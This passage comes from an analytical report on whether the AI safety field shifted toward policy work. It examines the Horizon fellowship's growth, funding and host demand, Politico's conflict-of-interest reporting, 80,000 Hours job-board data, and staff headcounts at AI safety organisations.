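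A record number of applications to an AI fellowship in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, would not by itself show that AI forecasts were responsible. A biosecurity fellowship outside Horizon had a record number that year, although AI forecasts gave people no obvious reason to apply. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time programme, chose 30 fellows for 2024 from about 350 applicants, the largest pool in its history, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023). The comparison is loose because it uses one year of one programme, which attracts working professionals who do not have to leave their jobs.

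Biosecurity also becomes a worse comparison over time. Some people who fear AI will help make biological weapons now treat biosecurity as part of AI policy, and expecting advanced AI sooner could make them more eager to work on biosecurity. The two groups were easiest to tell apart in 2022, when the programme was smallest.

### Faster and more specialised programmes

Counting only Horizon's cohorts understates the growth in AI fellowships, because other organisations started their own. In 2023 AAAS added a "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows in Congress, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Politico identified a similar number from Horizon that October, with five current or former AI fellows in congressional offices and committees. The AAAS cohort brought AI expertise to Congress, but it is poor evidence of AI safety's turn to policy, because its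 corporate backers had their own reasons to want well-informed staff in the offices that would regulate them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) ran its first fellowship in 2024, with 12 people working on AI policy for three months. That is more than the ten AI fellows in Open Philanthropy's first cohort, but a three-month research fellowship is much less work than a year in a Senate office. Adding up fellows across programmes can also count people twice. For example, the think tank RAND has hosted Horizon fellows, so a count of AI fellows at RAND would overlap with Horizon's.

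Horizon has expanded more through new programmes than through its original one. In 2025 it launched the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote course for people at any career stage who want to work on AI policy. The first two groups had more than 60 participants, over twice as many as that year's fellowship, and received about $400,000 in career grants. Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more participants a year. Because the course covers only AI policy, while the fellowship also takes people from biotechnology and other fields, Horizon's work as a whole has probably shifted towards AI, even if the mix of fields within the fellowship has not.

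In July 2026 Horizon also recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes it as a programme for people who can contribute to a federal office from their first day. Applications closed on 22 July for placements beginning "as soon as possible". Most fellows would have at least two to six years of relevant experience, and Horizon preferred people who had held a security clearance because they could start sooner. Salaries started at $170,000, far above the level Zwetsloot defended in 2023 as a way to select people who would later accept government pay.

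Horizon justified the new fellowship by saying that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly, with clear implications for security, and that officials had identified a shortage of expert staff. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was willing to train a graduate who might become influential many years later, whereas by 2026 Horizon was paying much more for people who could be useful within months. Either a belief that time is short or an urgent request from a federal agency would lead to such a change.

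## Did government offices want the fellows, or did funders supply them?

Government offices were willing to take the fellows, and several later offered them publicly funded jobs. But Open Philanthropy announced the programme two years before the Senate hearings of 2023, and the size of each cohort since then seems to have depended mainly on how many fellows the programme's staff could handle. Evidence of demand from offices is limited, because Horizon publishes the share of fellows who found a placement but not the number of offices that asked for a fellow.

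### What a free placement shows

Accepting a fellow costs a host office little. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, according to Binghamton University's notice of the latest round. In the first round, Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required. An office that takes a fellow on these terms expects the person to be of some use, but it may still be unwilling to employ an AI specialist itself. Members of Congress hire from a fixed allowance, so employing one could mean giving up a caseworker or a press aide.

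An office that hosts a fellow has to supervise them, and it can attract criticism for accepting staff paid by a donor with views on legislation. These burdens are small compared with paying a $105,000 salary, so accepting a fellow shows only that the office wanted the expertise at least a little. The Biden White House gave stronger evidence of demand when it used public money to reimburse Georgetown University for Ben Buchanan's salary.

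The number of offices competing for each fellow would measure demand better than the number of placements, but the only available figures come from older programmes. Open Philanthropy cited them in 2021 to explain why it expected nearly all its finalists to find hosts. TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019.

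Both figures predate ChatGPT, so Congress already wanted more free technical experts than these programmes could provide. The figures are weak evidence of demand for AI expertise in particular, because neither programme specialises in AI. Seven offers per fellow also does not mean that six offices went without, because an office turned down by one fellow can make an offer to another.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that most of its fellows get more than one offer, but it gives no average. Its January 2026 job advertisement, *Program Director (Talent)*, mentions an "ongoing flow" of requests from hiring managers, also without a number. Those requests could be its best evidence of demand, because a hiring manager usually has a vacancy and a budget, and an office can want a fellow without having either.

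### The 100 per cent placement rate

Horizon gave its placement rate as 100 per cent in January 2026 and nearly 100 per cent in July, but the meaning of these figures depends on whom Horizon counted. Under Open Philanthropy's original rules, applicants officially became fellows only after securing a host, so a placement rate for fellows would always be 100 per cent. The first round's result is more useful because Open Philanthropy counted finalists, all 15 of whom found hosts.

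If Horizon also counts finalists, everyone it chose for 2025 found a host while the Trump administration was cutting federal AI staff. That would show hosts were still willing to take fellows, but not that they wanted AI expertise as much as before, since an office that has just lost employees may be especially glad of free help.

The placement rate also combines government offices with think tanks, which took ten of the first 15 fellows. Some hosts had a financial reason to take fellows, since the $2.87 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for that cohort included grants to host organisations. One host was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to create. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this round had revealed "a real demand among the policy organizations", which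 include think tanks as well as government.

Interest in the fellows came from both parties. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fellows had also worked at the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. These hosts probably did not all share Open Philanthropy's outlook. Some took fellows after the press had publicised Horizon's ties to the funder, which suggests that they valued the help enough to accept some political risk.

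### Alumni on public payrolls

A permanent government job is the strongest evidence of demand, because a public body pays the salary from its own budget. By October 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its AI fellow full-time, an aide told Politico. The fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research. The Washington Examiner found two more fellows who received offers to stay in government, one placed at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

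All three cases support the demand explanation, and they also show what kind of expertise the government wanted. The House fellow supported work on export controls, and the fellow at the bureau studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Export controls appeal both to people who fear catastrophe from AI and to people who mainly want to keep advanced chips from China's military. A committee that hires someone to work on them may have only the second aim.

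The Horizon Institute for Public Service does not separate government from think tanks in its overall figures. It says that over 90 per cent of its alumni work in policy and government. In its call for the 2026 cohort, it said that all of them had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions or to graduate programmes, and gave five examples: a graduate school run by RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee, a national commission on biotechnology, the federal cybersecurity agency and the office that audits government spending for Congress.

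Horizon chose these examples itself. A fellow who stays at a think tank also counts as a success, so the totals don't show whether most alumni took government jobs or only a few did.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by a charity that advises donors, is more cautious. The charity's researchers interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in US policy after Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. Everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but the researchers judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers. All the fellows they interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Horizon selects people who want such careers, and some of them would probably have found a way in without it.

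### When the money arrived

Open Philanthropy was paying for policy expertise long before it started a fellowship. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to found CSET. The reasons it gave in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* concerned demand that did not yet exist. It expected calls for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly, and it wanted policymakers to have good advice by then. It also worried that the grant might be premature and that drawing attention to AI could lead to harmful early regulation.

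CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, said there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", according to *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*, a news report on the launch. As head of the new supplier, he had an interest in saying so. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report on the shortage of talent is some of the best evidence of early government demand. The report was therefore not wholly independent of the people Open Philanthropy funded, though one commissioner could not have dictated its findings.

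The Hewlett Foundation also saw a need for this kind of work. Its grant record, *Georgetown University*, lists a two-year grant of $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy then gave CSET far more, with grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. Open Philanthropy's records put its total support for CSET at about $102 million by the end of 2021, slightly more than the $97 million given in press reports.

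The 2021 grants to CSET also weaken one sign of an early policy turn, the near tripling of governance grants in 2022. The *Genealogy* dataset lists only $3.6 million in governance grants for 2021, so it must omit the CSET grants. Including them would raise the 2021 total to about $50 million and turn the 2022 rise into a sharp fall. Grants to smaller organisations may still have grown, but total governance funding was already high before ChatGPT.

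| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million over five years |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $2 million over two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $38.9 million over three years |
| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy | First fellowship cohort | $2.9 million |
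| 2022 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Horizon | $6.5 million |
| 2023 | Good Ventures | Horizon | $11.8 million |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | Horizon | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | Horizon | $3.4 million |

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave about two-fifths of this. Most of the rest came through donor-advised funds, which pass on money for donors whose names do not appear in the filings. Those donors could include Open Philanthropy's backers, people with no connection to them, or both.

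The year of a grant is also approximate. Horizon recorded $3.9 million in contributions for 2023, according to Cause IQ, another database of nonprofit finances. That is a third of what Good Ventures alone reported giving it that year, so Horizon must have recorded some of that money in a different year.

### Did the cohorts grow with the grants?

The funder clearly made the decision to start the fellowship, which it announced around the time of its second grant to CSET in 2021, before the Senate hearings and Cotra's shorter forecast. The cause of the later growth is less clear. Grants to Horizon rose from about $6.6 million in 2022 to $12 million in 2023, then fell to $11.5 million in 2024. Towards the end of those years, Horizon chose cohorts of roughly 20, 20 and 27 fellows. Funding thus rose about a year before cohort size did, as one would expect if the grants drove the growth and Horizon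 needed time to hire staff. But congressional interest and AI researchers' forecasts also changed most in 2023, so they could explain the larger 2024 cohort equally well. Three years of grants and two estimated cohort sizes are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

Horizon's first cohort cost Open Philanthropy about $191,000 per fellow. At that price, the 2023 grants could have paid for more than 60 fellows, about three times as many as Horizon chose that autumn. Horizon also had other programmes and second-term fellows to pay for, but it was not short of money overall. According to Grantable, it reported expenses of $222,005, $4.2 million and $5.2 million in three successive tax filings, which add up to less than a third of the recorded grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives a higher figure of $2.66 million for Horizon's first year as an independent nonprofit, but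 using that figure still leaves the total well under half of the grants.

This supports Horizon's statement that staff capacity was its main constraint. Founders Pledge told donors that more funding would allow Horizon to expand, which could also be true, since money pays for staff. But hiring and training people who understand both AI and Washington takes time, so even if funders quickly decided to fund a larger programme, its cohorts might not grow for several years.

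### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing companies that develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, three federal departments, and think tanks including RAND and CSET.

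Critics told Politico that this network was steering Congress towards speculative long-term risks and away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once and would focus on the wrong problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had close ties.

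Politico showed that fellows had access, but not that any had changed a bill. Photographs showed at least two at a closed Senate forum on AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little involvement in AI policy, and the House Science Committee said its fellow advanced the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. The most direct lobbying for licences that Politico found was by Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who said he had shared a proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND had received Open Philanthropy grants, but his case is evidence about the wider network rather than the fellowship.

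The conflict-of-interest objection applies whether or not a fellow changed anything. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy had listed both tasks among the likely duties of a congressional fellow. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had personally invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz said he would put any return back into philanthropy.

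Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied that money motivated the funder and argued that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. An Anthropic co-founder had in fact publicly opposed licensing that June. But these replies do not fully answer Stretton's objection, because the rule Stretton proposed would apply even to a fellow with no agenda and a donor with no financial motive.

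Disclosure was a separate complaint. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described the influence as covert, although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Horizon did not disclose how much of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot declined to tell Politico the share, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant.

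Both critics and supporters told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington lacked staff who understood technology, but they disagreed about who should meet that need. Raji said that groups concerned with current harms had far less money to place or promote their own experts. Funders therefore influenced which experts a congressional office could easily get, even if the office already wanted one.

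### Whom the programme selected

Horizon said it did not screen for beliefs, whereas in 2021 Open Philanthropy had asked applicants for "sufficient alignment" with longtermist priorities. In its call for the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

Applications for that second round closed on 15 September 2022, so its fellows were working in Washington when Politico published its investigation. Zwetsloot may have described Horizon's current practice accurately, but many of the fellows in question had come through a process that did select for agreement with the funder's priorities. By 2024, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* asked only for a demonstrated interest in emerging technology and did not mention any funder's priorities.

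Someone can share a funder's priorities but not its policies, for example by believing that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe while opposing licensing. The Washington Examiner reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. But the early criterion would probably have excluded a candidate who, like Raji, thought the focus on catastrophe was a mistake. So in the first two rounds, a Senate office could choose its fellow freely, but only from a group already narrowed by Open Philanthropy's criteria.

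### The surge in applications in 2025

In January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that applications across its programmes had more than tripled in a year, with well over 1,000 for the latest fellowship round alone. That round closed after most of Biden's AI recruits had left government, so the surge might seem to show that demand for AI experts had survived the cuts.

The rise in applications shows that more people wanted to work in policy. It does not measure demand from host offices, which do not submit applications. Candidates could have applied because they expected advanced AI sooner, because Horizon advertised more widely, or because other jobs had become harder to find. Government cuts could even have increased applications while reducing demand for fellows, if AI specialists who had lost federal posts saw the fellowship as a way back.

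Part of the increase also came from new programmes at Horizon. The tripled total covers all its programmes, including the recently added Career Accelerator and network for AI policy leaders. Horizon did not publish a growth rate for the fellowship alone.

The surge shows that Horizon had plenty of applicants, though it still wanted better ones. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was unsure whether enough suitable people would apply for future rounds. Four years later Horizon accepted at most about one in 30 applicants, and its 2026 cohort was only eight fellows larger than the previous one.

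## Do job postings show a turn to policy or only a larger field?

Job postings show that the AI safety field grew and that policy was a substantial part of it, but not whether policy's share increased. The 80,000 Hours job board, the main source, listed 67 per cent more AI-related jobs a month in 2024 than in 2023. About a quarter of the AI safety jobs it listed between March 2023 and March 2026 called for policy skills, but that figure is a single average over three years. Headcounts are better evidence of a turn. Among organisations counted in both 2022 and 2025, the non-technical share of staff rose from 28 per cent to about 40 per cent.

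### More jobs every year

According to the March 2025 analysis by 80,000 Hours, AI-related postings rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024, though employers still asked for research skills most often.

The increase in policy demand began about a year before 80,000 Hours ranked AI governance first in August 2024, although 80,000 Hours says the two coincided. The jobs are more likely to have influenced the ranking than the reverse, since 80,000 Hours gave the growing number of governance roles as one of its reasons for the change.

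Nonprofits advertised the most jobs for most of these two years, but companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024. President Biden had ordered federal agencies to recruit AI staff a few months earlier, and the UK had set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023. Nonprofits regained the lead before Donald Trump returned to office, so his cuts to federal AI staff cannot explain why governments fell behind again.

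A second analysis, published in 2026, used records from 80,000 Hours of 3,654 AI safety and security postings by 540 organisations, dated from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. It does not give yearly totals, but a footnote allows a rough estimate of the monthly rate. 80,000 Hours introduced a "strategy" tag in mid-2024, and the 298 postings with that tag made up 12.2 per cent of all postings after 1 June 2024. That implies about 1,210 postings before that date and 2,440 after it, or roughly 83 a month before and 115 a month after.

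Wen (2024), in *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board*, found that new jobs appeared on the whole board at a steady rate from October 2022 to February 2024, so these increases don't simply reflect 80,000 Hours adding more jobs of every kind. AI postings rose throughout 2023, so AI must have taken a growing share of the board. Either there were more AI safety jobs to list or 80,000 Hours was putting more of its effort into finding them. Neither shows that policy grew faster than technical work within AI safety.

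### How much of the board is policy work?

80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it requires. In the three-year records, 890 postings have a policy tag (24.4 per cent) and 1,571 have a research tag (43 per cent). A posting can have several tags, and "research" includes research on law and policy, so the ratio of nearly two to one between these tags is not the ratio of technical to policy jobs. Almost half of the policy postings (414) also have the research tag. Excluding those leaves 1,157 research postings, or 1.3 for every policy posting.

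Government jobs without a policy tag, such as testing models at the UK AI Security Institute, are also part of the turn to policy. The postings that either have a policy tag or come from an identified public institution number 1,064, or 29 per cent of the total.

Neither figure shows a change over time. Policy's share could have stayed at 24 per cent for three years, or it could have risen from 15 per cent to above 30. A change in the mix of employers could also move the share without anyone changing their priorities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, reports that only 14 per cent of postings at the leading AI companies have a policy tag, while nearly half ask for information security skills. If those companies advertised many more security jobs, policy's share of the board would fall even if policy hiring stayed the same.

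### How many of the policy jobs are in government?

The 2026 analysis sorted some employers by type, using simple rules. Academia meant organisations with words such as "university" in their names, and the AI companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Public institutions were those with a government in their name and any others the analyst was confident were in the public sector. The UK AI Security Institute has its own row in the table, and the figures for unclassified employers were calculated by subtracting the classified employers from the totals.

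| Employer | Postings | With a policy tag | Policy share of the employer's postings | Share of all policy postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 84 | 39% | 9% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 128 | 75% | 14% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 131 | 30% | 15% |
| Academia | 229 | 51 | 22% | 6% |
| Six AI companies | 645 | 90 | 14% | 10% |
| Unclassified | 1,954 | 406 | 21% | 46% |
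| All | 3,654 | 890 | 24% | 100% |

Public institutions therefore account for at least 212 of the 890 policy postings, or 24 per cent. Policy's share of all postings is almost the same, but this is a coincidence. The government figure is a minimum because nearly half of the policy postings came from employers that the analyst did not classify, some of which may be public bodies. If the unclassified employers had the same mix as the classified ones, the government share would be 44 per cent. The true figure is probably closer to 24 than to 44, since a government department is easier to recognise than a small company or a new nonprofit.

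Little of this was US government hiring. The UK AI Security Institute alone posted more than half of the public-sector jobs. The other 171 came from elsewhere in the UK, the US, the European Union and its member countries, Singapore and Australia. Even if all 171 had been American, that would be fewer than five a month. Brookings counted 318 US federal job listings that mentioned AI in 2024 alone. Most of those jobs either did not meet 80,000 Hours' criteria or went unnoticed, so the board is a poor guide to how many AI specialists the US government wanted.

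The UK institute shows that governments concerned about AI risk also hire technical staff. More than half of its postings list research skills and a third list software engineering. At the other public institutions, three-quarters of postings list policy skills and only 12 per cent list software engineering. A government that wants to test AI models itself needs many of the people that technical safety organisations are trying to hire, so government demand can enlarge technical safety work as well as policy work.

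Businesses also use "AI governance" for work that has little to do with catastrophic risk, such as checking that a bank's credit-scoring software complies with the EU's AI Act. A count of every vacancy with "AI governance" in its title would rise whenever new regulation took effect, even if nobody in AI safety had moved into policy. The 80,000 Hours figures avoid most of this problem because the organisation tries to list only jobs that can contribute to a career aimed at reducing the largest risks from AI.

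However, the separation is imperfect because 80,000 Hours also lists jobs mainly for the skills and connections they offer, so a policy posting may not involve catastrophic risk. The 90 policy postings at the six AI companies are especially hard to interpret because the same tag could cover both writing a company's rules for releasing dangerous models, which is AI safety work, and handling routine compliance, which may not be.

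### The missing years

Neither analysis covers 2021 or 2022, so neither can show whether policy postings were already growing before ChatGPT's release. This is a serious gap, because evidence from those years would best distinguish the three explanations.

Information about the earlier years is mostly indirect. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that people clicked on vacancies three times as often in 2022 as in 2020. Clicks measure readers' interest in jobs on every topic, not the number of jobs. 80,000 Hours also has a marketing team that brings people to its website, so clicks could have risen even if employers had not advertised more jobs.

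The Brookings count of federal vacancies covers these years, but it includes many kinds of technical jobs, so it cannot show how people in AI safety divided their effort.

*Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* offers a little evidence from an insider. In it, Karnofsky recalled in 2024 that about two years earlier he had found it hard to point readers to concrete opportunities to help with AI risk, but now he could recommend a good number of jobs at well-developed organisations. Many of the openings he knew best could contribute to a possible global system of safety standards, under which governments or companies would test AI systems for dangerous abilities and stop training or releasing them if they could not do so safely. He suggested that engineers consider the UK institute, and that people who wanted to enter government consider US policy fellowships, including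 Horizon's.

His account is evidence that both technical and policy jobs grew between 2022 and 2024, but not that policy's share did. He singled out software engineering as an especially valuable skill. He chose the employers on his list partly because they had at least ten open roles on the 80,000 Hours board, so the list does not independently confirm the board's figures. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies he recommended.

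### How 80,000 Hours shapes the figures

80,000 Hours staff choose the jobs on its board from suggestions by experts, colleagues and the public, and from the vacancy pages of organisations they know, which they check regularly. 80,000 Hours says they normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy when the employer and kind of job are familiar. They expect to miss jobs at new organisations, at large employers with too many vacancies to review, and outside the US and UK. Governments are usually large employers, and most EU bodies are outside both countries, so the board probably understates government hiring.

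80,000 Hours acknowledges that it may be most aware of nonprofit jobs because it is a nonprofit that works closely with others. It has also become better at adding jobs to its board over the years, which can look like growth in the field. An earlier redesign increased the number of vacancies on the board from about 20 to more than 100, although the number of such jobs in the world had not suddenly grown by that much.

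When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI, its job board's manager, Conor Barnes, said that staff would spend much less time looking for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate, and more time looking for AI safety jobs. Some of the increase after March 2025 may therefore reflect extra searching. This would not change policy's share of AI jobs if the extra searching affected every kind of AI job equally. But staff could have looked harder for policy jobs after ranking governance first, which would have raised policy's share, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

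A decision by 80,000 Hours about which jobs to list can look like a change in the job market. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours reported seeing fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI over the previous year. But after critical news stories about the company, it had restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, so an OpenAI policy job would not appear on its job board even if the company advertised it.

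The board also omits jobs that employers never advertise. Barnes estimates that more than 80 per cent of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public posting, compared with about 20 per cent of junior hires, so the board undercounts senior jobs far more than junior ones. It probably undercounts some policy work as a result. In the 2026 analysis, 34 per cent of the 349 postings with leadership titles such as "director" or "head" have a policy tag, compared with 24 per cent of all postings. If the unadvertised senior jobs are similar, policy's true share is higher than 24 per cent. However, Barnes was describing hiring within the movement, so his estimate may not apply to government agencies.

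One posting also does not always mean one job. An advertisement for the Horizon Fellowship would count once, although the programme chose 35 fellows for 2026. Some employers also post general applications, which are not for a particular vacancy. The analyst left these in the data and thought there were few of them, but *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists* describes a hand count in which nine of 40 operations jobs listed under AI safety were general applications.

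Other job boards offer little independent confirmation. *Working on AI Safety*, a page from the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals, says the organisation no longer maintains its own board and recommends the 80,000 Hours one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found surprisingly little recent public information about what governance organisations wanted to hire for, and the most thorough account it could find dated from 2023.

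80,000 Hours produces both the career rankings and the job counts, so they are not independent evidence of a policy turn. It judges which careers matter, searches for vacancies, decides which ones to list and tags their skills. It then cites the growth in governance roles as a reason to recommend governance. The growth may well have been real, but a mistaken belief that policy was becoming more important could have affected both the rankings and the counts.

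### Did policy's share of the workforce grow?

Headcounts begin in 2022, so they cover the gap in the job data. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives non-technical shares of 25 and 45 per cent, but these come from lists of different lengths. Comparing only the organisations that appear in both lists would be a fairer test.

The twelve non-technical employers in the 2022 headcount, which include GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had an estimated 76 people on non-technical work in 2022 and 166 in 2025. GovAI alone grew from 10 to 40. The technical organisations in the 2022 headcount had about 197 people then and between 200 and 240 in 2025, after three of them had closed. The 2025 figure is a range because the technical group Apart Research appears twice in that year's list, with different staff numbers. On this comparison, the non-technical share rose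 from 28 per cent to between 41 and 45 per cent.

One entry exaggerates the rise. The 2025 list counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, up from four in 2022, but someone who works there commented that perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing advanced AI. Counting six people instead of 25 lowers the 2025 share to between 38 and 42 per cent, which is still an increase of at least ten percentage points. The staff numbers are one person's estimates, but the comparison is the best evidence that policy took a larger share of the field.

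Part of the larger headline rise does come from the longer list. The itemised count of non-technical staff grew by about 400, from 86 to 489:

| Source of the increase | People added |
|---|---|
| The twelve employers named in 2022 | 90 |
| Organisations that started in 2023 or later | 195 |
| Older organisations missing from the 2022 list | About 118 |

The last group makes up nearly 30 per cent of the increase. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute founded in 2018, whose interests the same commenter thought too broad for it to be counted in full. Adding such organisations to a list does not mean that anyone moved into policy.

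Governments account for much of the new employment. Three public bodies that started in 2023 or later employ 85 of the 195 non-technical staff at new organisations: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This supports the demand explanation, but mostly for European governments. The US body employs only about one in eight of the 85, and US demand matters most for explaining the US fellowships.

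Public bodies account for only part of the turn. Without the three government bodies and the UK institute's 50 technical staff, new organisations have about 110 non-technical and 193 technical staff. The non-technical share is then 36 per cent, still higher than the 28 per cent among the organisations named in 2022. Nonprofits and advocacy groups also leaned further towards policy than the older field had.

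These comparisons leave out many people. One academic who works on technical safety objected that the list counts employees of AI safety organisations, when much safety work happens in places that do not use the label. The list also includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the non-technical employers but leaves out policy staff at Anthropic. The first omission could understate technical work and the second could understate policy work, so their combined effect on the share is unclear.

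Google Scholar profiles also suggest growth. About 45 people listed AI governance as an interest in 2022, and more than 300 did in 2025. Some had probably worked on the subject for years and added the label once it became familiar. There is no matching count for technical safety either, so the increase does not show whether governance's share of AI safety work changed.

Another early headcount, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, gives mean estimates of 580 people in technical safety and 100 in governance and strategy, a governance share of 15 per cent. Starting from that share would make the later rise look larger. But the estimates range from 125 to 1,848 people for technical work and from 48 to 268 for governance, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

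The policy turn gave governance a larger part of the field, but training programmes still favour technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. It identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and gives a rough guess that "mid-hundreds" of people complete them each year. If that means about 500, policy fellows make up around a fifth of technical and policy fellows combined.
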